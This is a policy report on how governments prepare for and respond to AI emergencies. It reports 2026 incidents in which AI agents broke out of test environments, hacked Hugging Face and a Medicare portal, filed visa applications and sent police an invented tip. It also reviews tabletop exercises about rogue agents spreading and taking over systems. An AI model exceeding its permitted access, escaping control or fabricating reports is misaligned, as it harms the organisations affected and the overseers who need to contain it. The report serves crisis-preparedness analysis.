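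The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, concluded in 2025 that the British government was underprepared for an AI-enabled disaster, such as a terrorist attack or the disruption of essential services. It recommended emergency powers to make AI companies share information and to restrict access to their models. Outsiders can read the law but not classified plans, so the finding is more reliable about missing powers than about what officials have privately prepared.

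Officials who assume that an AI emergency will look like a cyberattack could repeat the mistake made before Covid-19 of planning only for an influenza pandemic.

### The European Union

The EU has the most detailed legal requirements for reporting AI incidents. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

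A code of practice from July 2025 gives companies that sign it two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the act. The code counts the escape of a model's weights as a serious breach, even if the model copied them itself. A signatory in the traced case would therefore have had to tell the AI Office within five days, even if no one had been hurt. This improves on California's law, but five days is far too slow for an emergency.

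Article 73 of the act sets a separate reporting duty for companies that provide AI systems for high-risk uses, such as some medical devices. Once the rules on high-risk systems take full effect, these companies will report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. One failure could therefore lead the model's developer to report to the AI Office and companies that built products on the model to report to several national authorities.

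The code could also help governments plan, because it requires companies to define tiers of dangerous capability, including at least one that no current model has reached, and to estimate when they might go beyond the highest tier. If the estimates are honest, the AI Office will have some warning before a company builds a more dangerous system. The office could use that time to prepare, though the code doesn't require it to.

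The EU has a blueprint for responding to cyber crises, which the member states adopted in June 2025 as a non-binding recommendation. It applies to large-scale incidents, which overwhelm one country or significantly affect at least two. National technical teams share information about the attack. EU-CyCLONe, a network of the national authorities that manage cyber crises, puts together a shared assessment of the situation and advises political leaders. If the crisis is serious enough, the country that holds the rotating presidency of the Council, where national ministers meet, can activate the EU's procedure for political crises.

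The table shows who would probably do what if an American company's model, built into hospital software, failed in France, Germany and Poland on the same morning.

| Task | Who would probably do it |
|---|---|
| Keep patients safe | Each national government |
| Investigate the hospital software | Authorities in each country |
| Share technical information | National cyber teams, if they treat it as a cyber incident |
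| Deal with the model's developer | The AI Office |
| Bring governments together | The Council presidency |
| **Lead the whole response** | **Nobody by name** |

The lack of a lead is partly deliberate, because EU countries keep responsibility for their own security. This matters less when each country can repair its own damage. In this case, all three governments would need the same American company to fix or withdraw the model. The AI Office would have the legal relationship with that company but no responsibility for the hospitals. The blueprint is also written for cyber incidents. If the model had started giving wrong doses without an attack or security breach, officials might first have to agree on whether the blueprint applied.

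### Australia

Australia has chosen, for now, to handle AI incidents through its existing crisis management framework, which assigns each type of hazard a lead minister and a coordinating department. The government set out this approach in its National AI Plan, published in December 2025. In February 2026, the framework's list of hazards did not include AI. The closest entry was cyber incidents, for which the cybersecurity minister leads, the Department of Home Affairs coordinates and a national cyber plan sets out the response.

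Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, an Australian policy charity, argue in The Strategist that this is a poor fit. The framework defines a cyber incident as one that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or data. A chatbot that coaches somebody through making a biological weapon affects none of these. They say the same of a model that escapes its operator and copies itself, because the harm comes from the model's own behaviour rather than a break-in. They want AI treated as a separate hazard with its own crisis plan.

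Grundy and Sadler's biological example is more convincing than their example of the escaped model. Copying secret weights to an outside server does breach confidentiality, so officials could reasonably call it a cyber incident. A defender of the current framework could also fairly say that a blackout needs the same repair crews whatever caused it, and that a new plan for every technology would leave officials with too many. These points apply to dealing with the consequences, but they don't help with stopping the model, which is the aim of most of Grundy and Sadler's proposals.

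They would have officials decide in advance who may ask for each possible measure, such as restricting access to a model, returning to an earlier version or cutting off its computing power. Officials would also work out the side effects, since an essential service might depend on the model. AI developers, data centre operators and safety researchers would get to know the National Coordination Mechanism, which brings government and industry together in a crisis. Most of them are unfamiliar with it now.

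Grundy and Sadler also identify a possible gap in Australia's critical infrastructure law. The law sets out how the government works with companies that run essential services, including emergency assistance in some cases, but it does not treat running frontier AI as a separate source of risk. They recommend a review to make sure the law covers the most important AI computing companies. Even a perfect Australian law might not reach a developer in California, so they also want direct contacts abroad, especially in the United States. The breach of a Medicare portal later gave Australian officials a real case in which to test their arrangements.

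### How one study graded 24 countries

The World Internet Conference graded countries on their ability to respond to AI incidents as part of its November 2026 survey. It looked for public evidence of six things:

- an emergency plan or procedure that covers AI
- coordination between agencies
- an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024
- a response to a real AI incident since 2024
- a review or improvements after an incident
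- proof that officials or companies restored a system or checked the repairs.

Countries then received one of five grades, from S (the highest) to D. An S required a plan that covers AI, evidence of a review, either coordination or proof of recovery, and either an exercise or a response to a real incident. An A required the plan, one exercise or real response, and any one of coordination, review or recovery. About 40% of the countries earned an S or an A.

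A government could therefore earn an A with only a general plan that covers AI, a rule on coordination between ministries and a single exercise. On these criteria, TC260's guide should count as a procedure that covers AI, although it is addressed to companies. Australia's framework would be less likely to qualify, because AI was not on its list of hazards.

High-income countries were better prepared overall, but the survey doesn't combine its grades into a country ranking. It grades France, Germany and Italy individually, counting EU laws that apply directly in each country toward its grade. It doesn't grade the EU as a whole, so it can't show whether the 27 governments could act together.

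Only five of the survey's 24 countries reached the top two grades for controlling AI systems already in use. To qualify, a country needed an arrangement for suspending, withdrawing or taking over a system, and an authority had to have suspended, withdrawn or restricted one since 2024. Even a high grade may be weak evidence of readiness for an emergency, because the survey counts decisions by privacy regulators. In January 2025, for example, Italy's data protection authority restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over its handling of personal data.

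A "no" in the survey means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, which penalises countries with secret plans or hard-to-search official websites. The researchers included only rules and reporting channels that mention AI, so a strong general cyber law did not count. Two of the survey's main contributors, Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, are in China, one of the countries graded. The detailed criteria are public, however, so others can check the results.

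### Which documents say what to do

A document that mentions AI can be a long way from a contingency plan. The table separates the two.

| Document | What it contains on AI | Who has instructions for an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| China's national emergency plan | AI security on a list of dangers to monitor | Nobody specifically |
| TC260's guide | Types of incident, severity levels and advice for four phases | Companies, as advice |
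| Britain's National Risk Register | AI as a chronic risk, in the 2023 edition | Nobody |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties to manage risks and report incidents | Companies |
| EU cyber blueprint | No separate procedure for AI emergencies | Officials, if the incident is also a cyber crisis |
| Australia's National AI Plan | A commitment to use the existing crisis framework | Nobody specifically |

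None of these documents covers how officials should respond to an AI emergency that isn't a cyberattack. China and the EU have given companies fairly detailed instructions, much as the United States did in October 2026, but have published far less about what the government would do after a company reports an emergency.

General arrangements still fill many of the gaps, as a comparison on the six elements shows.

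| Element | China | Britain | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Severity levels for companies | Cyber categories only | Serious-incident definition; cyber threshold | Cyber definition only |
| Named lead | None public for AI | None public for AI | AI Office for developers; nobody for the whole response | Cybersecurity minister, if it is a cyber incident |
| Legal authority | Emergency Response Law and AI registration rules | General emergency law | AI Act and national laws | Critical infrastructure law, with doubtful coverage of AI |
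| Means to act | National cyber emergency team and regulators | AI Security Institute and cyber centre | AI Office and national cyber teams | Cyber responders, but many developers are abroad |
| Lines of communication | Fast cyber reporting; a new channel with the United States | Voluntary contact with developers | Reporting duties and EU-CyCLONe | A national mechanism with few AI contacts |
| Rehearsal | Drills for other disasters | National exercises on other hazards | Regular cyber exercises | A national exercise programme that could include AI |

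The lack of anyone in charge should be the easiest gap to fill. A British prime minister or the Chinese State Council could name a lead department for AI emergencies without a new law. Australia could add AI to its list of hazards. The EU would find it harder, because 27 governments would have to accept someone else's authority. Building contacts with developers takes longer, and a government whose AI comes mostly from California may most need to read the American plan.

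## How did governments respond to the AI incidents of 2026?

Between July and October 2026, AI companies disclosed incidents in which their agents, usually during tests, had broken into outside computers or misused public websites. Some agents got online through security flaws or misconfigured tests, and others had internet access from the start. No government is known to have stopped any of these incidents while it was happening. In the table, "authority" means any public body that could have acted, including the police.

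| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When an authority learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 18–19 July, with early signs in late May | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 5 days at most |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| Anthropic and Meta models breach other organisations during tests | Unclear | July, for Anthropic | Unclear; public disclosures from 30 July | Unclear |
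| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |
| Anthropic agents submit US visa applications | May and August 2026, though one account says August 2025 | Unclear | 8 October | 5 weeks to 14 months |

### The attack on Hugging Face

The FBI heard about the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion with no reported government help. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that the company used an open-weight Chinese model to do so. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement. The company did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind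 breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Paganini (2026) reported in *Reuters* that OpenAI staff found the evidence in their logs that weekend, after Hugging Face's announcement. The two companies first spoke on about 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day. OpenAI told Reuters that the article contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them. OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally.

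In an August report, described by Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, OpenAI said that models under test had reached the open internet by 26 May, 46 days before the attack began, and that an internal team had noticed. The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If developers had been required to report escapes from a test environment, and not only the damage that follows, officials might have had six weeks' notice.

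How much OpenAI knew is still disputed. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, spent six days at the company, mainly examining the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July. They did not determine when OpenAI became aware of it. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 9 September and asked for documents by 1 October, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. He alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue.

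Little is publicly known about what the US government did in the meantime. The FBI declined to comment. OpenAI said it had outside help from the security firm CrowdStrike and the two research organisations, but it named no government agency. Officials may have formed a coordination group under the federal cyber plan without announcing it, or they may have rated the attack as not severe enough to need one.

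In either case, they apparently did not identify the source. An investigator with a list of security contacts at the main AI developers could have asked each developer to search its logs as soon as Hugging Face reported that an AI agent was involved. Nobody has said whether the FBI did this. Going by the published timeline, OpenAI searched its logs because it had read about the attack.

### Breaches during outside tests

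On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*. The models were working in, or interacting with, another company's test environment. Meta disclosed a similar case a few days later. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) says that a contractor, Irregular, misconfigured a security test, which gave Meta's model internet access. The model then broke into another company's systems and made changes.

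It is unclear when either company told the government. Cases like these also make it harder to decide who should report. The developer owns the model, the contractor runs the test and may see the problem first, and the victim may not know that an AI system was involved. A reporting duty that applied only to developers would depend on the contractor telling them promptly.

More disclosures followed, and IBTimes UK notes that some came out only after independent researchers had found the incidents.

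### The White House talks in August

On 4 August, White House staff met representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). They discussed a new voluntary framework for testing AI models. Under the framework, developers would give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, and agencies would test them before wider release. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the test standards are classified and that the White House announced no agreements after the meeting.

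The White House did not plan to publish the rest of the framework either. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions who said that only participating companies would see the details. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that the White House did not explain why when asked. Hours after the meeting, OpenAI reported two more breaches.

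There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them. It is harder to justify hiding the procedure from companies that might want to take part or allied governments that might need to work with it.

The framework would also have been a poor defence against the July attack. An unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of it. The company says the model was a research prototype that it never meant to release, so a review before public release would not have covered it.

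*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that lawmakers were criticising the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". By contrast, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the closed meetings were creating a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than the previous administration's rules.

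The administration does not appear to have answered the "ad-hoc" charge directly. The closest reply came from an official named Alm, who said in Cybersecurity Dive that the focus on innovation had not changed after the incidents. He accepted that AI carried "substantial risks" but said the administration did not want "the bureaucrats to define this space", because even the smartest people don't know where the technology is going. President Trump said on 7 August that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business", according to Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*.

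Alm's point is a reasonable argument against detailed rules for building AI, but a much weaker one against deciding who responds when an agent escapes, because that decision doesn't require a forecast. The lawmakers' description therefore seems fair about emergency response. The administration had also cancelled an earlier requirement for developers to share safety test results with the government, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, so it was now asking companies to volunteer some of the same information.

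Congress responded mostly with letters. On 10 August, House Democrats asked OpenAI and Anthropic to explain the breaches and asked the Speaker to hold hearings. Both companies replied, but Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) said on 2 September that neither had been open enough.

Three other Democrats later asked five companies to list, by 2 October, every unauthorised attempt their models had made to access outside systems. Their letter said that agents had entered the websites of the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Education Department without permission, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*. As members of the minority party, the three can't compel the companies to provide the list, but Democrats will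 take control of both chambers in January 2027.

### The Medicare portal

Australia's case is the best documented, because its government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from them. The times below are Australian.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into a Medicare statistics portal |
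| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past tests |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate, the digital intelligence agency, and take the portal offline at 6 p.m. |
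| 16 September | The directorate contacts OpenAI's Australian team |
| 17 September | The agency briefs advisers to its minister, Katy Gallagher |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

Some reports give the delay before OpenAI's email as 84 days, because they date the breach in American time and the email in Australian time. The agent obtained non-public statistics and file names. OpenAI and the Australian government found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

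Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September and said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that he also called the use of a public mailbox unacceptable. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". That might justify delaying a detailed report, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning on the first day.

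The government's response was also delayed. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The Department of Home Affairs was meant to coordinate the response, but its National Office of Cyber Security learned of the breach only on 19 September, four days after the portal went offline. The AI Safety Institute found out the same day, after an adviser in the minister's office asked whether anyone had contacted it. The agency's security chief explained that his staff had focused on checking and fixing the flaw. The directorate helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, but it was scheduled for five days later.

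Services Australia had rated the incident "low" impact, which partly excuses the slow escalation. Its technical staff also responded reasonably well, closing the portal about four days after they found the email. But the rating reflected only the harm discovered by then, and officials did not learn how seriously ministers took a break-in by an AI agent until they briefed them.

The documents also show that officials worried about publicity. On 18 September, the security chief said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to announce the breach without Australia's consent. Governments often withhold details until they have fixed a flaw, but the affected website was already offline, and a warning might have helped other agencies with similar websites.

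Albanese set up a taskforce to investigate the breach, look for gaps in the law and consider whether anyone had committed a crime. Government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken Australian law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which cites Australia's ABC. The assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, said the government planned to introduce an AI safety bill by the end of the year.

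### Visa applications and a false tip

In a milder case, Anthropic told US officials on October 8 that its agents had submitted 20 visa applications on a live State Department website during testing. The department had not processed any of them, and the agents had not hacked its systems.

Sources disagree about when AI filed the 20 visa applications. PJ Media's opinion article *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who placed 19 in August 2025 and one in May 2026. MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, places all 20 between May and August 2026. The later dates have slightly better support and would make the delay for the August applications five to ten weeks, compared with more than 13 months on the official's dates.

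The Super Intelligence Force, then less than a week old, responded the next day. It said that companies must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. It said "this notification and remediation process is not optional" but named no penalty for ignoring it. The statement, as reported, also didn't specify which office a company should call.

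Anthropic had also notified the Philadelphia police the day before it contacted federal officials. On 18 July, one of its models had invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it through a public website. A spam filter caught the message before it reached detectives.

### How the delays compare with the deadlines

OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach at least 29 days after recording it. California's 15-day limit, the main American reporting deadline in force, probably didn't apply, because the breach hurt nobody and did not clearly meet the law's test for deception. The European code of practice set a five-day limit, but it would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia, because those reports go to the EU's AI Office.

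In September, about a week after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI promised to disclose incidents faster. It said it would do so publicly within six business days if they were ready to disclose, or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. It had taken about 20 business days to notify Services Australia privately.

A stricter deadline would have helped less than these figures suggest, because the deadline is counted from when a company discovers an incident. In two cases, the dates are known well enough to estimate what a 24-hour rule would have changed.

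| Case | Days before the company noticed | Days before it told an authority | Total with a 24-hour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 | At least 29 more | Up to 55 instead of 83 |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 | 9 more | 73 instead of 81 |

Most of the delay came from companies not knowing what their agents had done. Anthropic found most of its cases through a review of old transcripts that began in July, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a similar review of billions of test and training runs. A government that wants to hear about an escape within a day therefore needs both a reporting deadline and companies that monitor their agents as they work.

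### Who could have ordered a halt

No government is known to have ordered a company to stop anything in response to these incidents. Hugging Face ended the July attack, a spam filter blocked the false tip, and Australia shut down one of its own websites. Nobody detected the Medicare agent's actions while they were happening.

The companies chose their own restrictions. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and limited researchers' access to it, accepting that tighter controls would slow research. Anthropic had already cut off live internet access for cybersecurity tests and some other high-risk tests. In October, it extended the ban to all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught this kind of behaviour, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*. These steps were sensible, but each company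 could decide when to reverse them.

Citing national security, the US government ordered Anthropic in June to bar all foreigners, including the company's own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, as the Russian news site Mail.ru reported. The order came before the companies disclosed any of these breaches. It showed that the government was willing to give an AI company a direct order, so the lack of one in July may mean that officials saw no need for it.

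Governments had little need to respond, because none of the incidents caused mass harm and the companies cooperated once they knew what had happened. The incidents therefore can't show whether a government could stop an agent whose developer refused to help, or find a model that had copied itself elsewhere. They also can't rule out the existence of a secret government plan, and other incidents may have gone undetected or undisclosed.

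The 2026 incidents are better evidence about communication, because a warning about a minor breach may have to pass through the same inboxes and offices as a warning about a catastrophe. OpenAI's email gave Australia the kind of practice that American counties get from minor alerts at nuclear plants.

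## What have crisis exercises shown?

The incidents of 2026 were mild, so officials have to use invented scenarios to practise for a worse AI crisis. They have done this many times, mostly in short games that research institutes organise. Players have often struggled to tell what kind of event they were facing, relied on AI companies for basic facts, and wished they already had a written plan. The games are good evidence of what a plan should contain, but weaker evidence of how a government would perform.

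### RAND's two-hour crises

The best-documented series is RAND's "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers disagree on the exact definition. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* says that researchers had used the same format to study the spread of nuclear weapons before they used it for a game about information warfare. They ran that game, set in an imaginary conflict between Iran and the United States, six times in the first half of 1995.

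Each AGI game lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players. They usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They ask questions, discuss the options and recommend a response to the president. The scenario then advances, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. Players need no preparation, and they represent their assigned departments but don't have to imitate real officials.

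A notetaker records which judgements the discussion depended on, and which capabilities and "playbooks" (ready-made plans) the players wanted. In some games, players also work out what the government could have done before the crisis.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain why RAND chose this approach in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They expect the United States to make most of its AGI policy in response to crises, because the technology's effects are too uncertain for officials to settle everything beforehand. But officials can still prepare for those crises.

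By October 2025, RAND had run 52 games using nine scenarios, with about 13 players per game and more than 1,400 player hours in total, according to Girven, who works on the project. He described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND has since claimed "hundreds" of simulations on its web page *"Day After" AGI Games*, without giving an exact number.

### The Robot Insurgency game

RAND ran this scenario four times over about two months, beginning in spring 2025. The table shows what the players knew at each of their two meetings.

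| | First meeting | Second meeting, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| What has happened | A cyberattack through self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted much of the country | AI agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories |
| Who is responsible | Nobody knows, though there are reports of similar attacks around the world | The AI agents, which nobody controls |
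| What is still unclear | Whether more attacks are coming | What the agents want, and how to communicate with them |

At the first meeting, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition including China. If the culprit was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A president could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first week might rule out the right response the following week.

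The players identified some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening cyber defences around essential infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attacker might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive, even disruptive, steps.

A week is a plausible time for finding the culprit, since OpenAI took about that long to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. In the game, the organisers told the players the answer, but a real government might have to wait for a company to search its own records. The players wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, but noted that it might need to partner with AI companies, which employ most of the people with the right skills.

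In all four games, players doubted that the United States could shut down connected machines on a wide scale. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also couldn't estimate how much harm their emergency measures would do.

Players in two of the games disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy potentially dangerous machines as a form of civil defence. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed for the response. Both groups wanted a plan for public messages, but neither game settled what to ask people to do.

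By the second meeting, players in every game wanted to attack the rogue agents but were unsure how. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then and that the useful work had to happen before the crisis. They wanted a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and indicated that the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one.

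RAND lists seven capabilities and five playbooks that the players wanted. The table sorts most of them by the six elements of a contingency plan.

| Element | What players wanted |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A way to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner, and to tell an accident from an attack |
| Named lead | Nothing on the lists |
| Legal authority | Rules of engagement for a hostile AI agent |
| Means to act | Targeted shutdowns, rapid analysis of AI models, ways to counterattack, and backups for finance, food and health care |
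| Lines of communication | Secure communications, contacts with the makers of connected machines, a back channel to China, and plans for public messages |
| Rehearsal | Nothing on the lists |

The format probably explains why nobody asked for a named lead. Players start with a committee, a chair and a job each, so they don't have to work out who is in charge. The Crimson Contagion pandemic exercise, which involved working agencies, exposed confusion over who was in charge. A game that starts in the White House also skips the hours when somebody has to recognise a warning and pass it upwards. Australia lost time at that stage after the Medicare breach.

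### A race with China and an engineered virus

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six games using a RAND scenario about a rival's sudden advance, with no attack. US intelligence first reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. Then a leading US company announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

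The players had to decide whether to believe either claim, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. They also had to judge whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would were more willing to consider aggressive measures, even ones that could make a conflict with China more likely. Such measures would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

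The players also disagreed over values. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow its progress or speed up American work, for example by relaxing energy rules or giving companies access to classified data. Those who worried most about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the US lead for an understanding with China. A contingency plan can speed up the technical assessment, but it can't settle which danger matters more. Unless the president had given guidance beforehand, advisers would have to argue about that during the crisis.

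*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten games with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

Players disagreed about whether AI merely worsens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether officials should restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. They gave the highest priority to better disease surveillance and early warning, which would be just as useful against a natural outbreak. Governments could therefore do much of the preparation for this kind of AI crisis by fixing their existing pandemic plans.

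The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological dangers, held a similar tabletop exercise at the 2025 Munich Security Conference for senior figures from government, industry and research. NTI (2025) argues that existing arms control institutions, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, are too slow and lack the capabilities to manage the risks that AI adds.

### Officials in Europe and Canada

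In 2026, RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran Day After exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in each country.

The crisis concerned FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had public money and political backing. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. At first, the officials could at least pressure the developer. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the officials lost that leverage.

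Players lost time debating whether the attacks were an emergency or a routine problem because nobody had defined a national AI crisis. This delay is the best evidence from any of these games for agreeing on a trigger in advance. The officials also had no independent way to measure how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they depended on risk assessments from the company that had the most to lose.

Ministers' political backing for FlowGPT also made it harder for them to act against its developer, a national champion. They would have had to admit that they had backed a dangerous product and accept the economic cost of acting against the company. The American scenarios don't have this difficulty in the same form. A government with a stake in an AI company could face the same conflict of interest in a real emergency. Letting an official with no responsibility for the investment declare the crisis could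 limit that conflict.

The participants wanted agreed thresholds for escalation and a review of how exposed essential services were to AI-enabled attacks. They found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings. They also suggested using public funding and government contracts to make developers share more information.

Canada's exercise looked further ahead. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives attended, on the condition that nobody would reveal who had said what. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the five possible futures that they considered for 2030:

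- AI progress stalls, and people learn to control existing systems better.
- AI becomes much more capable, though still short of AGI, and society comes to depend on it in dangerous ways.
- Several competing groups control superintelligent systems, which could lead to war.
- One group controls the only superintelligent system, which could lead to tyranny.
- Nobody can control a superintelligent system.

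The report's main recommendation is that governments prepare for all of these, including the possibility that somebody builds AGI or superintelligence within five years. It devotes much more space to preventing an uncontrollable system than to responding to one. The workshop therefore shows that officials close to Canada's prime minister took the danger seriously enough to spend a day on it, but it doesn't show that they had decided who would do what.

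Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, gives players more freedom to choose their own strategy. Its facilitators drew their lessons from 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity strongly affected how AI developed, and unexpected crises could change its course dramatically. These are the facilitators' impressions of a game they ran themselves, so they are weak evidence of how often real agreements would fail. But they give diplomats reason to ask whether an AI agreement made in calm conditions would survive the first serious incident.

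### What the companies rehearse

In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) drew on interviews and five more RAND exercises to study what businesses and civil society could do about advanced AI. They doubt that governments alone can manage the risks in time, partly because private firms do most of the advanced research. In most AI emergencies, the developer would be the first organisation able to act, so its own rehearsals matter.

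Little is public about AI crisis exercises. Axios reported on 9 October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for the aftermath of an AI disaster. The executives think the most likely disaster is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water, according to *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), as republished by the Lebanese news site Ya Libnan. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

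The reported planning is mostly political. Executives expect the public and Congress to turn against the industry, and they are trying to educate lawmakers now to influence the laws that would follow. This contingency planning is meant to protect the companies after the harm has happened. OpenAI told Axios that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios and don't treat any of them as inevitable. Those exercises may well cover stopping an escaped model, but the company gave no details. Anthropic declined to comment.

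The insiders know the technology well, but their forecast deserves some caution because Axios didn't name them, and people who spend their days planning for a disaster may overestimate how soon it will come. In September, Anthropic's chief executive described one prominent scenario, in which a swarm of AI agents takes over the internet. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI* quotes Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, who called that scenario "far-fetched".

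### How much a game can prove

An exercise's findings depend partly on the scenario its organisers choose. Smith and colleagues deliberately emphasised loss of control, so their game can't show how likely it is. They also withheld the attacker's identity at the first meeting, which almost guaranteed that players would call for better ways to identify attackers. By the second meeting, the agents had spread around the world, which partly explains the players' pessimism. If the players had discovered the agents an hour after the escape, they might have concluded that a quick response could work.

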